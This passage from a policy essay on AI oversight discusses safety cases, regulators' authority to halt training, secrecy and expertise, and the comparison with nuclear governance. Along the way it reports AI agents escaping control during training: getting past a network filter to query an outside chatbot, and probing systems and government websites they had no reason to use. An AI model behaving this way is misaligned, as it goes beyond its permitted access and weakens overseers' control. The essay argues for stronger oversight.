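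Many current rules require less than a safety case. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the usual requirements, which include a published safety framework and an assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities. A framework describes what a company intends to do about risk in general, whereas in a safety case the company has to argue that a particular training run is safe enough.

Suppose OpenAI had needed a safety case to resume its tests on 7 July. Its main claim might have been that someone would stop the test within an hour if an agent began to attack another company. OpenAI had evidence that it had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but this evidence would not have supported the claim. A reviewer who asked how anyone would notice an attack would have learned that the monitors were not running.

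A safety case works only if the reviewer questions its assumptions. Boeing produced safety assessments of MCAS, but some rested on false assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. A safety case with the same assumptions would have changed nothing unless someone at the FAA had understood and challenged them. The Nimrod's safety case failed for similar reasons.

Several rules would make it harder for AI safety cases to become paperwork. The reviewer should work for someone other than the developer and be able to refuse permission. Staff who object should get a written answer. Barkett and colleagues want such objections to go to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release the product. They also recommend that, before each release, staff describe a plausible series of decisions that ends in failure, because this forces people who expect success to argue the other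 side.

Each safety case should also list the conditions that would invalidate it. Brundage and colleagues propose this for audits, whose conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The problem is worse for training runs, because the developer writes the case before the resulting model exists. A safety case for a training run should therefore name a measure, such as the share of tasks in which agents probe systems they have no reason to use, and the value at which the developer will stop training.

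### Authority to stop

When an operation becomes dangerous, someone must actually stop it. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations. In civil aviation, the regulator can ground every aircraft of one type. The FAA had that power after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash but let the aircraft keep flying, and 157 more people died in a second crash before it grounded the MAX for 20 months. So legal authority is not enough if the people who hold it are slow to believe there is a danger.

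AI companies stopped work several times in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that it paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead links the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

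These pauses were expensive, and they count against the view that competition makes it impossible for AI companies to stop. The response in September was also much firmer than the one on 27 June. But the companies decided for themselves what to stop and for how long. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it had also been confident on 7 July. By contrast, an airline cannot return a grounded airliner to service until the regulator agrees.

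Simple arithmetic shows why the decision should not rest with the company alone. Suppose a pause costs $C$, would prevent an incident with probability $p$, and the incident would cost $L$. The pause is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose a pause costs a company $5 million and the incident it would prevent would cost the company $50 million. If the company counts only its own losses, it has reason to stop when the probability of the incident, $p$, is above 10 percent. If the incident would also cost other people $450 million, the company should stop when $p$ is above 1 percent. Between 1 and 10 percent, well-informed, rational managers who count only the company's losses would keep going when they should stop. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would narrow this gap, but only if they can afford the damages.

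US proposals have mostly avoided giving outsiders a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a framework with a compulsory government test before release. The testers could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. A small agency would miss many deadlines. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before release.

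A veto can also fail, because officials who are blamed for disasters but get no credit for useful products may refuse too often. A sensible first use of the veto would be on restarts after a serious incident, because these are rare, the company has already stopped, and officials have a specific failure to ask about.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Cost is a weak objection to incident reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a short notice at once and a full account after it has dealt with the problem. They also point out that if a company must report only what its own risk assessments find, it can save money and trouble by assessing less. A law that requires reports therefore has to require a minimum level of assessment as well. Audits and safety cases cost more, and the expense would burden small developers most, which is a good reason to require them only for the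 most capable systems.

The need for secrecy is a more serious problem. A detailed report on how agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and auditors could leak a model or a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises, and publishing a shorter version of the findings. Financial auditors already work under similar rules. But secrecy can also go too far. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, so a warning could stop at the state agency that receives it.

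Regulators' lack of expertise is the hardest objection to answer. The FAA had certified aircraft for decades but did not understand a program on the 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier AI mainly by building it, so each year of progress leaves outsiders further behind. An inspector who doesn't understand the system may be worse than no inspector, because the public will trust the approval.

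Governments can reduce the gap by hiring. Another bill introduced on 18 November would create a pilot programme to recruit AI specialists from companies and universities. Some researchers in Hatz's review propose that private firms audit security and management while government staff test the models for dangerous abilities. Reviewers also don't need to match the developers in everything. For example, no one needed to know how to train a model to ask whether the monitors were running on 7 July.

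### The nuclear comparison

Critics often object that AI is too different from nuclear technology to be governed by similar institutions. Software is harder to inspect than fuel rods, which can be counted, because a company can copy or change it in seconds. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning. Experts also still disagree about the dangers of AI, while the nuclear danger was clear to everyone after Hiroshima.

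Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It gives people useful concepts, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and helps them see what will not work. For example, many of these researchers doubt that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor AI. However, Hatz included only works that used the comparison to make recommendations, so most of their authors already thought the comparison was worth making.

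The objection is strongest against plans for international control, which depend on physical material that inspectors can find. It weakens the case for audits, incident reports and the authority to stop work much less, because the best evidence for those comes from factories in Gujarat, airlines and aircraft carriers. Safety cases began in the nuclear industry, but offshore oil operators also use them, even though an oil platform has little in common with a reactor. A harder problem for AI is that developers may not know enough about their models to write an honest safety case.
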